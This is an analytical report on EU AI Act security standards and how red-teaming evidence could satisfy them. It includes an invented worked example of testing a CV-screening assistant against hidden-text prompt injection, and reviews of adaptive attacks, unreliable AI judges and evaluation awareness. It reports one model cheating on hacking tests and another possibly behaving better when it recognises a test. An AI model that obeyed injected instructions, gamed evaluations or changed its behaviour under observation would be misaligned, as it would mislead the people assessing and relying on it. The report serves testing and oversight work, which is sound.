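Van der Veer represented the Netherlands in Working Group 5 of JTC 21, which is drafting the cybersecurity standard prEN 18282. His *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* (2024), a message to OWASP's board, explained that OWASP's involvement in the standard had until then depended entirely on him. He had been passing the group material from the AI Exchange, where he had assembled 35 experts. The experts provided it free of copyright and did not require credit. Some participants had questioned OWASP's status because it is not an official standards body.

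To formalise this, OWASP applied in January 2024 to become a liaison organisation of CEN and CENELEC. Van der Veer wrote that the European countries approved the request in a vote after six weeks. For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP could read working documents, contribute material and attend meetings. He does not list voting among these rights. In early July he was still waiting for CEN and CENELEC to confirm they had received OWASP's signed agreement.

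Van der Veer's *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025), another message to the board, reported that the working group had approved the security standard. The standard had gone to the Commission and EU countries for consultation on 7 February 2025, with results due a month later. But the public enquiry did not open until May 2026.

These were two different steps. In slides from May, Hallensleben (2025), the chair of JTC 21, reported that the Commission and its AI Office had held a "stocktaking review" that February. He said it produced a "shared understanding of remaining gaps", and he expected most public enquiries to start from the third quarter of 2025. The February consultation that van der Veer described was probably part of this review, and the draft evidently needed more work.

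In December 2025, ETUC reported that the Commission would review each draft standard again before its public enquiry, to assess whether it was eligible for harmonisation. The Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. No public comparison of the February 2025 text with the May 2026 draft appears to exist, so outsiders can't tell what the committee changed or how much of OWASP's material it kept.

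The OWASP AI Exchange claims on its website to have shaped both the draft European standard and ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. It also states that the EU member states elected van der Veer co-editor of the European work. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have confirmed either claim publicly. The draft's foreword names only the committee and its working group, but that doesn't count against van der Veer, since standards rarely name their editors. The phrase "EU member states" is at best loose, because the members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards organisations, including those of Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

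The draft contains one possible trace of OWASP's influence. CEN-CENELEC based its definitions of data poisoning and model theft on a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, to which van der Veer says OWASP contributed. This doesn't prove that OWASP's experts wrote those definitions. No definition in the free sample credits OWASP, but the experts supplied their material on terms that didn't require credit.

Van der Veer had a reason to present the contribution favourably. He told the board the work would give OWASP "great exposure" and proposed a press release. Still, his messages describe specific dates, fees and procedures to colleagues who could have checked them. It is reasonable to accept that OWASP took part and supplied material, but the claim that it shaped the standard is unproven.

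OWASP's contributors worked on the standard again in 2026. The OWASP AI Exchange credits 17 people with an "EU AI Act standard review in summer 2026", around the time of the public enquiry. Nine are based in the United States, including one who works at OpenAI. The credits do not show what the reviewers proposed or whether the committee accepted any of it.

### The legal effect of borrowed text

Suppose the committee has copied a sentence from the AI Exchange into the standard's clause on adversarial testing, and the Commission later cites the standard. A provider that meets the clause would then gain the presumption of conformity. The OWASP page would still have no legal effect of its own, so a provider that had followed the same sentence there would have to show that its test met the clause.

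In a European standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. If the committee included OWASP's advice only as a recommendation, or put it in an informative annex, a provider could ignore it and still conform to the standard.

The two texts will also diverge, because a published standard stays fixed until the committee revises it, while OWASP's volunteers can change the AI Exchange at any time. If they add an attack in 2028 that the standard does not cover, the recruitment firm could skip it and keep its presumption of conformity. But if an inspector used that attack to manipulate the tool, the authority could cite the OWASP page as evidence that competent testers already knew about it.

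## A worked example: test evidence for a recruitment assistant

A firm that uses NIST's and OWASP's guidance well can produce most of the test records that Annex IV requires for a recruitment tool. It still has to set its own limits, test for discrimination and explain why its evidence satisfies the Act. The case below and its test results are invented. A Spanish software firm builds an assistant that scores each CV from 0 to 100 and shows recruiters a shortlist of the highest scorers. The assistant runs on another company's language model, which the firm reaches over the internet and cannot inspect. The firm will start selling the assistant in January 2028, a month after the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin.

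Recruitment is in point 4 of Annex III, so the assistant is high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates. The firm could not avoid the label by leaving the final decision to a recruiter, because a tool may still be high-risk if it materially influences that decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

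### The risk entry

The firm starts with what applicants do. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and detected hidden text meant to influence screening in about 1% of them. More than 90% of those CVs hid extra qualifications rather than instructions, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from a job advert. If the firm tested only hidden instructions, it would miss the more common method. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether any of the hidden text worked.

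In the firm's entry, an applicant hides text in a CV, the assistant scores the CV too highly, and an honest applicant loses an interview. To rate this risk, the firm uses the method in AESIA's *Risk management guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency. The method multiplies a probability from 1 to 3 by an impact from 1 to 5, then compares the result with the highest score the firm will accept. The firm chooses 3 for probability, because strangers write the CVs and nothing yet stops them from hiding text, and 4 for impact. The resulting score of 12 is above the firm's maximum of 4.

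These are rough categories, so a score of 12 does not mean three times the danger of a 4. The firm could also reach 4 just by changing its mind about the probability. To prevent this, it decides in advance to lower the probability rating to 1 only if the assistant passes a measured test.

### The limit and the test plan

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on CV screening, compares each manipulated CV with the same CV without the added text. It counts an attack as successful if the model obeys the instruction, the score rises by more than ten points out of 100, or the CV moves up to the most favourable verdict. The firm adopts the ten-point rule. It also scores each clean CV five times. The scores for any one CV never differ by more than four points, so the firm is unlikely to mistake random variation for a successful attack.

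The firm sets a 1% limit on the success rate of hidden instructions and the same limit for hidden qualifications. It justifies the figure using a job with 1,000 applicants. If ten of them (1%) hide text in their CVs and 1% of those attempts succeed, about one such job in ten would have a manipulated score. Recruiters read every shortlisted CV and should catch some of these. The firm writes down and dates this reasoning before testing starts.

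It then works out how many attempts it needs. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and it is approximately 3/*n*. A limit of 1% therefore needs about 300 attempts with no successes. The firm could also allow a few successes if it made more attempts:

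| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 55% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% |

A tool with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass any one of these plans only about 5% of the time. A good tool is more likely to pass the longer plans, but they cost more to run. The firm chooses 300 attempts and must keep to that plan. If it added attempts whenever it disliked the result, a bad tool would have more chances to pass.

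Two employees who did not build the assistant carry out the tests with an outside specialist. They write a new attack for each attempt and vary the wording, language, file type, hiding method and CV. Half the attacks assume an ordinary applicant, and half assume someone who knows how the firm's defences work. Without this variety, 300 attempts could provide no more evidence than a much smaller number. Suppose the testers put each of ten wordings into 30 CVs, and the wording alone decided whether an attack worked. They would in effect have made ten attempts, and if all ten attacks failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 26%.

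### Results, fixes and retests

In May 2027, hidden instructions succeed in 24 of 300 attempts, or 8%. This is consistent with the supplier's report that the model refuses nearly all harmful requests. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) explains that attacks on CV screening target the evaluation of a candidate, while jailbreaks try to defeat content restrictions. A request to score an engineer highly contains nothing harmful for the model to refuse.

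The firm adds a filter that compares the text its software extracts from a CV with an image of the page, and deletes anything a reader couldn't see. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because hidden qualifications look like real ones once software has extracted them. They tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs. Two found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated CVs. The third found 87%, but about 99% of its alarms were false.

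The filter deletes hidden text without rejecting the applicant, because automatic rejection would punish honest applicants whose CVs were flagged by mistake. Even the specialised detector that Zhang and colleagues used for their main count had an estimated false-alarm share of 14%. Decorative text or fragments left by file conversion often caused these false alarms.

In July the testers make 300 new attempts and two succeed. The sales manager wants to release the assistant because the measured rate, 0.67%, is below the 1% limit. But the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.1%, since an assistant with that true rate would produce two or fewer successes 5% of the time. The plan allowed no successes, so the assistant fails.

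Both successful attacks used instructions in visible text, which the filter leaves in place. The firm now marks the CV as material to assess and tells the model never to follow instructions inside it. In Barach's benchmark, filters alone left 16.7% of attacks effective, while this kind of separation stopped them all. However, Barach's simulated screening model looked for instructions only outside the marked area, which largely guaranteed the perfect result. A real language model may still follow instructions inside the marks, so the firm has to test its own. Separation also does nothing about hidden qualifications, because the model is supposed to consider qualifications. The firm therefore keeps the filter too.

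In September the testers repeat the 26 attacks that worked before and make 300 new attempts. None succeeds, and the upper bound on the success rate falls just below 1%. Another 300 attempts with hidden qualifications also fail. The firm reduces the risk's probability rating to 1, which lowers the risk score from 12 to 4.

The May and July reports stay in the file. A tool that stayed at exactly 1% throughout would have about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three rounds by luck. An inspector needs to see all three rounds, and what the firm changed between them, to judge whether luck explains the September result.

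### Attackers who keep trying

A persistent attacker could still succeed against an assistant that passes the test. If the true success rate were 0.5%, half the firm's limit, 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The attempts could come from one applicant who applies for many jobs or from 100 applicants who each try once.

That calculation understates the risk from an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. Someone who can see the scores will drop the wordings that do nothing and improve the ones that gain a few points, so the chance of success rises with each attempt. Once an attack works, the same person can reuse it with a much better chance than 0.5%, and can post it online for others to copy. The firm's 300 attempts measure how often a varied set of attacks works, not how long a skilled person would need to find one that does.

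The firm therefore gives the specialist three days with an account that shows the scores. The specialist finds no working attack. This result can't be expressed as a percentage, so the report lists the time spent, the access allowed and the methods tried. Real applicants never see their scores, but one of them could open a trial account as an employer and practise an attack there. AESIA's *Cybersecurity guideline* suggests keeping a history of inputs and raising an alarm when very similar ones arrive, and the firm does this for trial accounts.

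### Differences between equally qualified applicants

None of these tests shows whether the assistant scores women below equally qualified men, and OWASP's LLM list has no entry for discrimination. Annex IV requires the firm to document the metrics it uses to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, so the firm designs a separate test. It runs this test on the September version because the security fixes may have changed the assistant's scores.

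The firm writes 1,000 invented CVs and makes two copies of each, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. It decides in advance that the entire 95% confidence interval for the difference in shortlisting rates must lie within two percentage points of zero. If the rule required only "no statistically significant difference", the firm could pass more easily by testing fewer CVs.

| Result for each pair | Number of pairs |
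|---|---|
| Both copies reach the shortlist | 280 |
| Neither copy does | 660 |
| Only the man's copy does | 40 |
| Only the woman's copy does | 20 |

The assistant shortlists 32% of the men's copies and 30% of the women's. AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* (2025) lists several possible metrics for such a comparison, and the result depends on which one is used. The ratio of the two rates is 0.94, which would easily pass the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that US regulators use. But if names made no difference, the 60 pairs with different outcomes should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only about 1% of the time. The confidence interval for the difference in rates runs from 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, so the assistant fails.

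The firm removes names before the model sees a CV. The two copies are then identical, so repeating the test would prove nothing. Instead, the testers write 1,000 new pairs in which other details suggest the applicant's sex, such as a career break to care for a child, and recruiters confirm that both applicants are equally qualified. This time the assistant shortlists only the man's CV in 25 pairs and only the woman's in 22. The interval runs from −1.0 to 1.6 points, and the assistant passes.

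Equality law may be stricter than the firm's limit. Treating someone worse because of their sex is direct discrimination, and EU law does not set a percentage of cases in which it is allowed. The firm also needs comparable tests for other characteristics, such as ethnic origin, age and disability.

Invented CVs have a legal advantage. Article 4a, which the European Union added to the Act in July 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as real applicants' ethnic origin, to detect bias, but only if they cannot do so effectively with other data, including synthetic data. If the invented CVs are too unrealistic, the firm will already have evidence of why it needs real ones.

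### Where the records go

The table uses the point numbers in the European Commission's published text of Annex IV. The NIST and OWASP entries show where a firm could find the practice.

| Record | Source of the practice | What the firm adds for the Act | Annex IV point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk entry and score after the fixes | NIST: Map and Manage | Harm to honest applicants and their rights | 5, with foreseeable harms in 3 |
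| The 1% limits and the ten-point rule | NIST: Measure 1.1 | Reasons based on the assistant's purpose, dated before testing | 2(g) and 4 |
| Attack plan | OWASP: Red Teaming Guide | Links to the types of attack in Article 15(5) | 2(g) |
| May, July and September reports, with logs | OWASP: original and retest reports | Signatures, dates and versions | 2(g) |
| Filter and separation | OWASP: AI Exchange | Why these measures suit this assistant | 2(h) |
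| Comparison of women and men | NIST: Measure 2.11 | Groups that EU equality law protects | 2(g) and 3 |
| Facts about the underlying model | NIST and OWASP: supply-chain checks | Information from the supplier under the written agreement | 2(a) |
| Changes to the assistant and plans for retesting | NIST: Manage 4.1 | Results before and after each change; monitoring after sale | 2(f), 6 and 9 |
| List of frameworks used | None | Editions, and how the firm met each requirement | 7 |

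AESIA advises that each test record contain at least the date, the data and system versions, the results and the signatures of those responsible. For a model from another company, the firm should give the model's version, refer to its documentation and explain why it chose that model. *TechOps*, by Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, offers open-source templates for this kind of file. The firm must keep the file available to authorities for ten years after the assistant goes on the market, so staff who never met the testers may have to defend it.

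### How a supervisor might challenge the file

The 1% limit is easy to challenge, because the firm justified it with a single job and an inspector could consider all its customers together. If they receive two million CVs a year, 1% contain hidden text and 1% of those attacks succeed, the assistant will give 200 manipulated scores a year. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching requirements such as cybersecurity to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. On that approach, the firm could answer that each successful attack may deprive someone of an interview, which is serious but much less severe than a danger to life, and that 1% is an upper bound, so the true rate is probably lower. It could also promise to lower the limit to 0.5% as sales grow, which would require about 600 test attempts without a success.

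The ten-point rule is harder to defend. Barach cites experiments in which adding self-promotion reliably improved a candidate's ranking when candidates were similarly qualified and few others did it. A gain of six points might therefore decide who gets an interview, yet the firm would count that attack as unsuccessful. Because the firm kept every score, it can recount the results with a threshold of five points, which is still more than the random variation it measured. If any attacks succeeded under that rule, the firm would have to fix the assistant.

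The inspector may also doubt the testers' skill. The firm can show the specialist's experience, the access the testers had and the range of attacks they tried. AESIA's guide refers readers to NIST documents and to MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems, so a Spanish inspector should recognise attacks described in those terms. But the inspector might make 50 attempts with a newer method and succeed three times. If the true success rate were 1%, three or more successes in 50 would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so the firm could not blame bad luck. It would have to accept that its tests did not cover the new method, then repair the assistant and retest it.

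The firm has least control over changes in the underlying model. If the supplier updated the model in February 2028, the September 2027 results no longer describe the product in use. AESIA gives the example of a red team running an automated set of attacks after every change to the model. The firm's best protection is a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version until it has repeated all its tests, including the comparison of women and men.

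If the supplier won't agree to that, the firm can run 30 attacks every night as an alarm. If the success rate rose to 10%, each night's run would have a 96% chance of detecting the rise. But even if all 30 attacks fail, the upper bound on the success rate is almost 10%, so that result would not show that the assistant still meets its 1% limit.

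## Which testing methods authorities could rely on

An authority could rely on a fixed benchmark to show that a product has a known weakness. It would need results from skilled attackers who adapted their methods to that product before it could conclude much about resistance to attack. Neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have published a list of red-teaming methods it accepts, so an inspector has to judge the method as well as the result.

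### Signals from the authorities

The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance on the duties themselves is to follow. The Commission planned to develop guidelines on the high-risk requirements during 2026 (*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*). If it names testing methods, it will most likely do so there. Those guidelines would not be binding, but a provider that ignored a method named in them would probably have to explain why.

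The Commission must also adopt binding rules on what plans for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions should contain, according to a Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*. These plans are for trials under Article 60, so the rules are unlikely to specify what a red team should try.

The Code of Practice's appendix on evaluations gives the most detailed indication of which testing methods authorities could rely on, though it covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk. AESIA's guides refer Spanish providers to NIST and MITRE ATLAS but are not binding. For high-risk systems, the acceptance-criteria clause of prEN 18282 could matter more than either, but only once the Commission cites the finished standard.

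| Method | What it measures | Could another team repeat it? | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark suite | How often a model fails on a known set of prompts | Yes, with the same model version, settings and scoring | Computing time and scoring | New attacks, and often the software around the model |
| Automated attack tool | Whether a program finds a working attack within a given budget | Mostly, if the testers publish the tool and settings | Computing time, sometimes hundreds of thousands of queries | Attacks that need human ideas |
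| Expert red team | What particular people can achieve in a given time | The procedure, but probably not the exact findings | Skilled labour | Whatever those people do not think of |
| Public competition | Whether anyone in a large group finds a weakness | Hardly, because the participants and their knowledge change | A platform, organisers and people to check entries | Harms that only specialists would recognise |
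| Outside evaluation | Any of the above, with testers from outside the company | Only with the same access | Time before launch and access to unreleased versions | Whatever the provider keeps out of reach |

### Fixed benchmark suites

The best-known attempt to apply benchmarks to the AI Act is COMPL-AI, which researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released in October 2024. They translated the Act's requirements into technical ones, matched these to existing benchmarks and tested 12 language models. They found shortcomings in the models' robustness, safety, diversity and fairness, and in the benchmarks themselves.

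Those results are now out of date because the laboratories have replaced the models. The mapping is still useful for finding a test that bears on a particular requirement. But COMPL-AI gives scores between 0 and 1, and the Act does not set a passing score. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the project at the time as a first step towards technical requirements, but this gave it no legal effect.

How much a perfect score proves depends on how rare the failure is. Kaur (2026) calculated this for eight evaluation suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, including AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. If a model would respond harmfully to 1% of such prompts, it has a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure. At a true rate of 0.1% the chance is 59%, and at 0.01% it is 95%. Kaur, who works for a security company's research arm, assumed these rates instead of measuring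 them, but the arithmetic holds whatever the real rates are.

A test on AdvBench that finds no failures is therefore good evidence that a model has no common failure, but almost no evidence that it has no rare one. A laboratory would need about 30,000 independent prompts to have less than a 5% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. Kaur argues that some catastrophic risks cannot be ruled out by any benchmark of a feasible size, and that the honest course is to say so and rely on other evidence.

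Real test suites also provide less information than their size suggests, because their writers often produce many prompts from one template. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25, and results within each group are only slightly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

Some prompts do not test for harm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the AI companies' usage policies forbids. Of ten prompts on political activities, the team judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was harmless in two, yet a model that answered all ten would look dangerous in the test results.

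Conversely, real attacks may look nothing like the benchmark. Kaur compared two well-known suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This is weak evidence against the suites, since most users are not attacking anything. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether the benchmark prompts resemble them. Recruitment has unusually good evidence of real attacks, because Zhang and colleagues' study of real CVs shows what applicants hide in them.

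### Attackers who adapt

A developer can make a product pass a fixed test without making it secure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

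Two of the 12 defences make the model's intended task more explicit, much as the recruitment firm does when it marks a CV as material to assess. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The recruitment firm's 300 failed attempts are better evidence than a fixed set would be, because its testers wrote new attacks and half of these assumed knowledge of the defences. An inspector who had read this study would still want to see an adaptive attack on the firm's own defence.

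The study has limits as legal evidence. Nasr and colleagues chose which defences to test and gave their attackers ample computing power, so the 90% figure is not an estimate for defences in general. They tested whether a defence could be broken, but did not try to measure how much effort it took. That effort matters because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of security. At least until someone publishes it, an attack that takes a cluster of processors a whole day is a smaller threat to a recruitment tool than one an applicant can type in a minute.

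Automated tools can repeat their attacks after every update, which few companies could afford to have experts do, but they can be slow. One common method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a single short piece of text. Nasr and colleagues note that expert humans routinely do better than existing automated attacks. If a tool finds nothing, an authority learns that this tool's search failed within its budget, but rather little about whether a person with a new idea would succeed.

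The same team held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Against the two defences described above, the participants produced 265 and 178 successful attacks. These counts show that the defences can fail in many ways, but not how likely any one attempt is to work. A later competition would also attract different people who had read about the earlier attacks, and a lower count might only mean that fewer good attackers took part.

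### What a failed attack is worth

When an expert tries a hundred attacks, each based on the result of the last, the attempts are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A single campaign can still be as informative as thousands of benchmark prompts if it distinguishes safe products from unsafe ones.

Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break 90% of unsafe products and 10% of acceptably safe ones. The campaign would then be nine times as likely to fail against a safe product as against an unsafe one (90% against 10%). If it would instead break 85% of safe products, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe one (15% against 10%). A report that gave only the success rate against unsafe products, which is 90% in both cases, would hide this difference. The percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real red team.

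A provider could estimate the first of them with a positive control, meaning a version known to be weak. The recruitment firm already has one in its May version, which failed in 8% of attempts. Its specialist found no working attack in three days on the September version. The firm could give the May version to another specialist of similar skill, without saying which version it was. If that person also found nothing, the first specialist's result would be poor evidence that the September version is secure.

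Estimating how often the campaign breaks a safe product is harder, because someone first has to establish that the product is safe. Kaur suggests stating an upper limit where no estimate is possible. Few providers will do even this, but an authority could reasonably ask any red team whether it has ever found a weakness it was not told about.

### Evaluation by outside bodies

An outside evaluator can find a fault that neither the public nor an inspector with a customer account would see. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested versions of OpenAI's model with different safeguards. One early version had the separate filters around the model switched off, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. This version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied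 an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

Someone who tested only the production version would therefore have seen a perfect result even though one of its two layers of protection was barely working. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It had the updated versions for only the last week of that period. That is a short schedule for a serious subject, and it leaves little time to fix a second fault that takes longer to repair.

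Another team could repeat the test only if OpenAI gave it the same unreleased versions. SecureBio is independent, but it too can test only the versions OpenAI prepares. The AI Office's powers to demand access could close that gap, and the Code's rules on external evaluators narrow it for signatories. For the recruitment firm, a national authority or notified body would have to fill the same role, probably with less money and fewer specialists.

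### Success rates that cannot be compared

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, describe a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another. For the first method, the experimenters generated 392 responses to each harmful request and scored only the one most likely to count as a success. For the second, they generated and scored a single response. If each response had just a 1% chance of succeeding, 392 independent responses would have a 98% chance of including at least one success. The comparison therefore does not show which method is better.

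The Microsoft-led team also sent each plain request, with no jailbreak, 50 times at a setting that makes responses more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, though with a different scoring system. An inspector who sees a high success rate should ask what rate the same number of attempts without a jailbreak would have produced.

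The reported rate of harmful results also depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. Kaur points out that users receive responses, and the figures don't show what share of those were harmful. If a prompt counted as harmful whenever any of its five responses was, the share could be from 0.24% to 1.2%. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful cases and cases tested.

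Testers also disagree on what counts as a successful attack. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had AI judges rate responses from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) had people rate responses from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or higher, which includes partial help with many caveats. It also counted instructions that would not work in practice, as long as the model had tried to comply. The same response could be a success in one study and a failure in the other, and both rules are defensible.

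### AI judges that grade wrongly

Testers who collect thousands of responses usually have another AI model grade them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four such judges' verdicts on 596 responses with the majority view of three people. One judge was a classifier trained for this task, and the others were small general-purpose models given written instructions. The attack success rates below are calculated from Gao's figures.

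| Judge | Harmful responses it caught | Share of its alarms that were correct | Resulting attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | n/a | n/a | 45% |
| Trained classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

So a provider could report 53% or 3% for the same responses. The wording of harmless text around a harmful response also affected the verdicts. When Gao added such text without changing the harmful part, each of the three general-purpose judges reversed its verdict on 57% to 100% of the responses it had correctly flagged. The classifier reversed 3%, but an attack that used its internal parameters fooled it in 21 of 30 cases.

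Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the share of alarms that are correct. This works for the classifier, whose rate falls from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. It makes the other judges' rates slightly less accurate, because they mainly err by missing harm. The study had only one author. It also used models that were already old and did not try to improve the judges' instructions, so a good modern judge may do much better. A provider that claims its judge does better should have to show it with human-checked samples from its own product.

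Trained judges can also do badly. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human-checked responses to attacks on four models, all of which an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) Four other judges then scored a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Their average accuracy was little better than guessing, and the paper gives it as 53% in one place and 57% in another.

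That finding applies to responses that had already misled one judge or been flagged by it, not to the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test and are much easier to grade. It is still worrying for attacks that make thousands of attempts and stop when the judge flags a response, because the attack may have found a mistake by the judge instead of a weakness in the model. Using several judges did not solve this, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

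Judging errors can distort comparisons even when a judge is equally accurate on both products. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. The reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harm in the first system and raises more false alarms about the second.

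The recruitment firm largely avoids this problem. It counts an attempt as successful if a CV's score rises by more than ten points, which a simple program can check. A laboratory that tests for help with weapons has no such number and needs people who can recognise a dangerous response. An authority should generally trust a result more when it rests on something observable, such as a changed score, a deleted file or a sent email.

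### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it works out that someone is testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, says in a note of 9 September that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and tells readers to consider the results alongside the findings on awareness of evaluation.

A dispute over one test of that model shows why this matters. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking problems and a way to cheat on them. The model never tried to cheat, while another OpenAI model, Sol, did so most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the situation was contrived. In at least half the runs, GPT-6 Astra had reasoned about how it would be graded. The result might therefore show that the model is honest, or only that it noticed the trap.

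The objection does not prove that the model would have cheated elsewhere. A model can also reason about a grade without changing its behaviour because of it. An authority could ask the laboratory to report results separately for runs with and without such reasoning. A large gap would be a warning sign, but a small one would not be fully reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

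More realistic tests should help. OpenAI also simulated how GPT-6 Astra would behave in deployment, using traffic from its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent, and included outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The recruitment firm can make its own tests more realistic at low cost by mixing its test CVs into batches of ordinary ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether models treat obviously invented CVs differently, so this would be a precaution against a possible problem.

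### What could count as a standardised protocol

Article 55 requires standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. The obvious source is the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which are preparing a series on testing AI.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Registered as a project in April 2025 |
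| ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8 | Quality of generative systems that take and produce text | Working-group draft |

"TS" stands for technical specification, which is less settled than a full international standard, and "AWI" stands for approved work item. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI. It could help a laboratory organise its tests, but it is only an overview.

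ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will be more relevant. It is meant to define red-teaming terms and describe how to identify risks, plan an exercise and carry it out. DIN lists 15 April 2025 as the start of the project. Its stated scope is "technology-agnostic guidance", so it probably won't list attacks or set a number of attempts, and two laboratories could follow it and run very different tests.

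ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is to contain requirements as well as guidance, and to explain how to analyse and document results. Its methods include red-teaming. That makes it the best candidate of the three for a protocol under Article 55, but it builds on Part 7 and covers only text. An agent that sends email or runs code would need further testing. No part of the series gives a presumption of conformity.

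Government institutes have produced shared testing tools faster than standards bodies have produced shared rules. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and an international network of these institutes has run joint tests to compare methods. Inspect could qualify as a standardised tool under Article 55 because anyone can use it to run the same test. But its users still choose what to test, and a laboratory that ran an outdated set of prompts would not meet the article's requirement that testing reflect the state of the art.

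Until something better exists, a laboratory could write its own protocol. It would specify the testers' time and access, what they know about the product, the unit of counting, the criterion for success and the share of verdicts that people check. It would also include a version of the product with a known weakness as a control. Kaur proposes a reporting template that covers many of these items, and a laboratory already knows most of them when it runs the test. A strict reader of Article 55 would have less reason to reject such a protocol if several laboratories used the same one.

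### Fixed methods against flexible ones

Supporters of fixed methods want results they can compare across countries. Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 for this reason, and the proposal covers benchmarking and red-teaming under "standardised testing approaches", according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. The Commission also leans towards fixed methods, as it asks for reproducible tests in harmonised standards.

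The best argument for a fixed test is legal. A company that faces a fine of up to 3% of its turnover should be able to find out beforehand what it has to do. Two competitors with equally secure products should not get different verdicts because one had a more inventive inspector. Small firms gain most from a fixed test because they can run it without hiring someone to design one.

By contrast, Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence has to be tested against attackers who adapt to it. Their results are hard to dispute, since the 12 defences they studied failed against such attackers, though most had scored very well on weaker tests. The timing also favours their argument, because ISO and IEC registered their red-teaming project in April 2025, six months before the study appeared, and have yet to publish a document from it.

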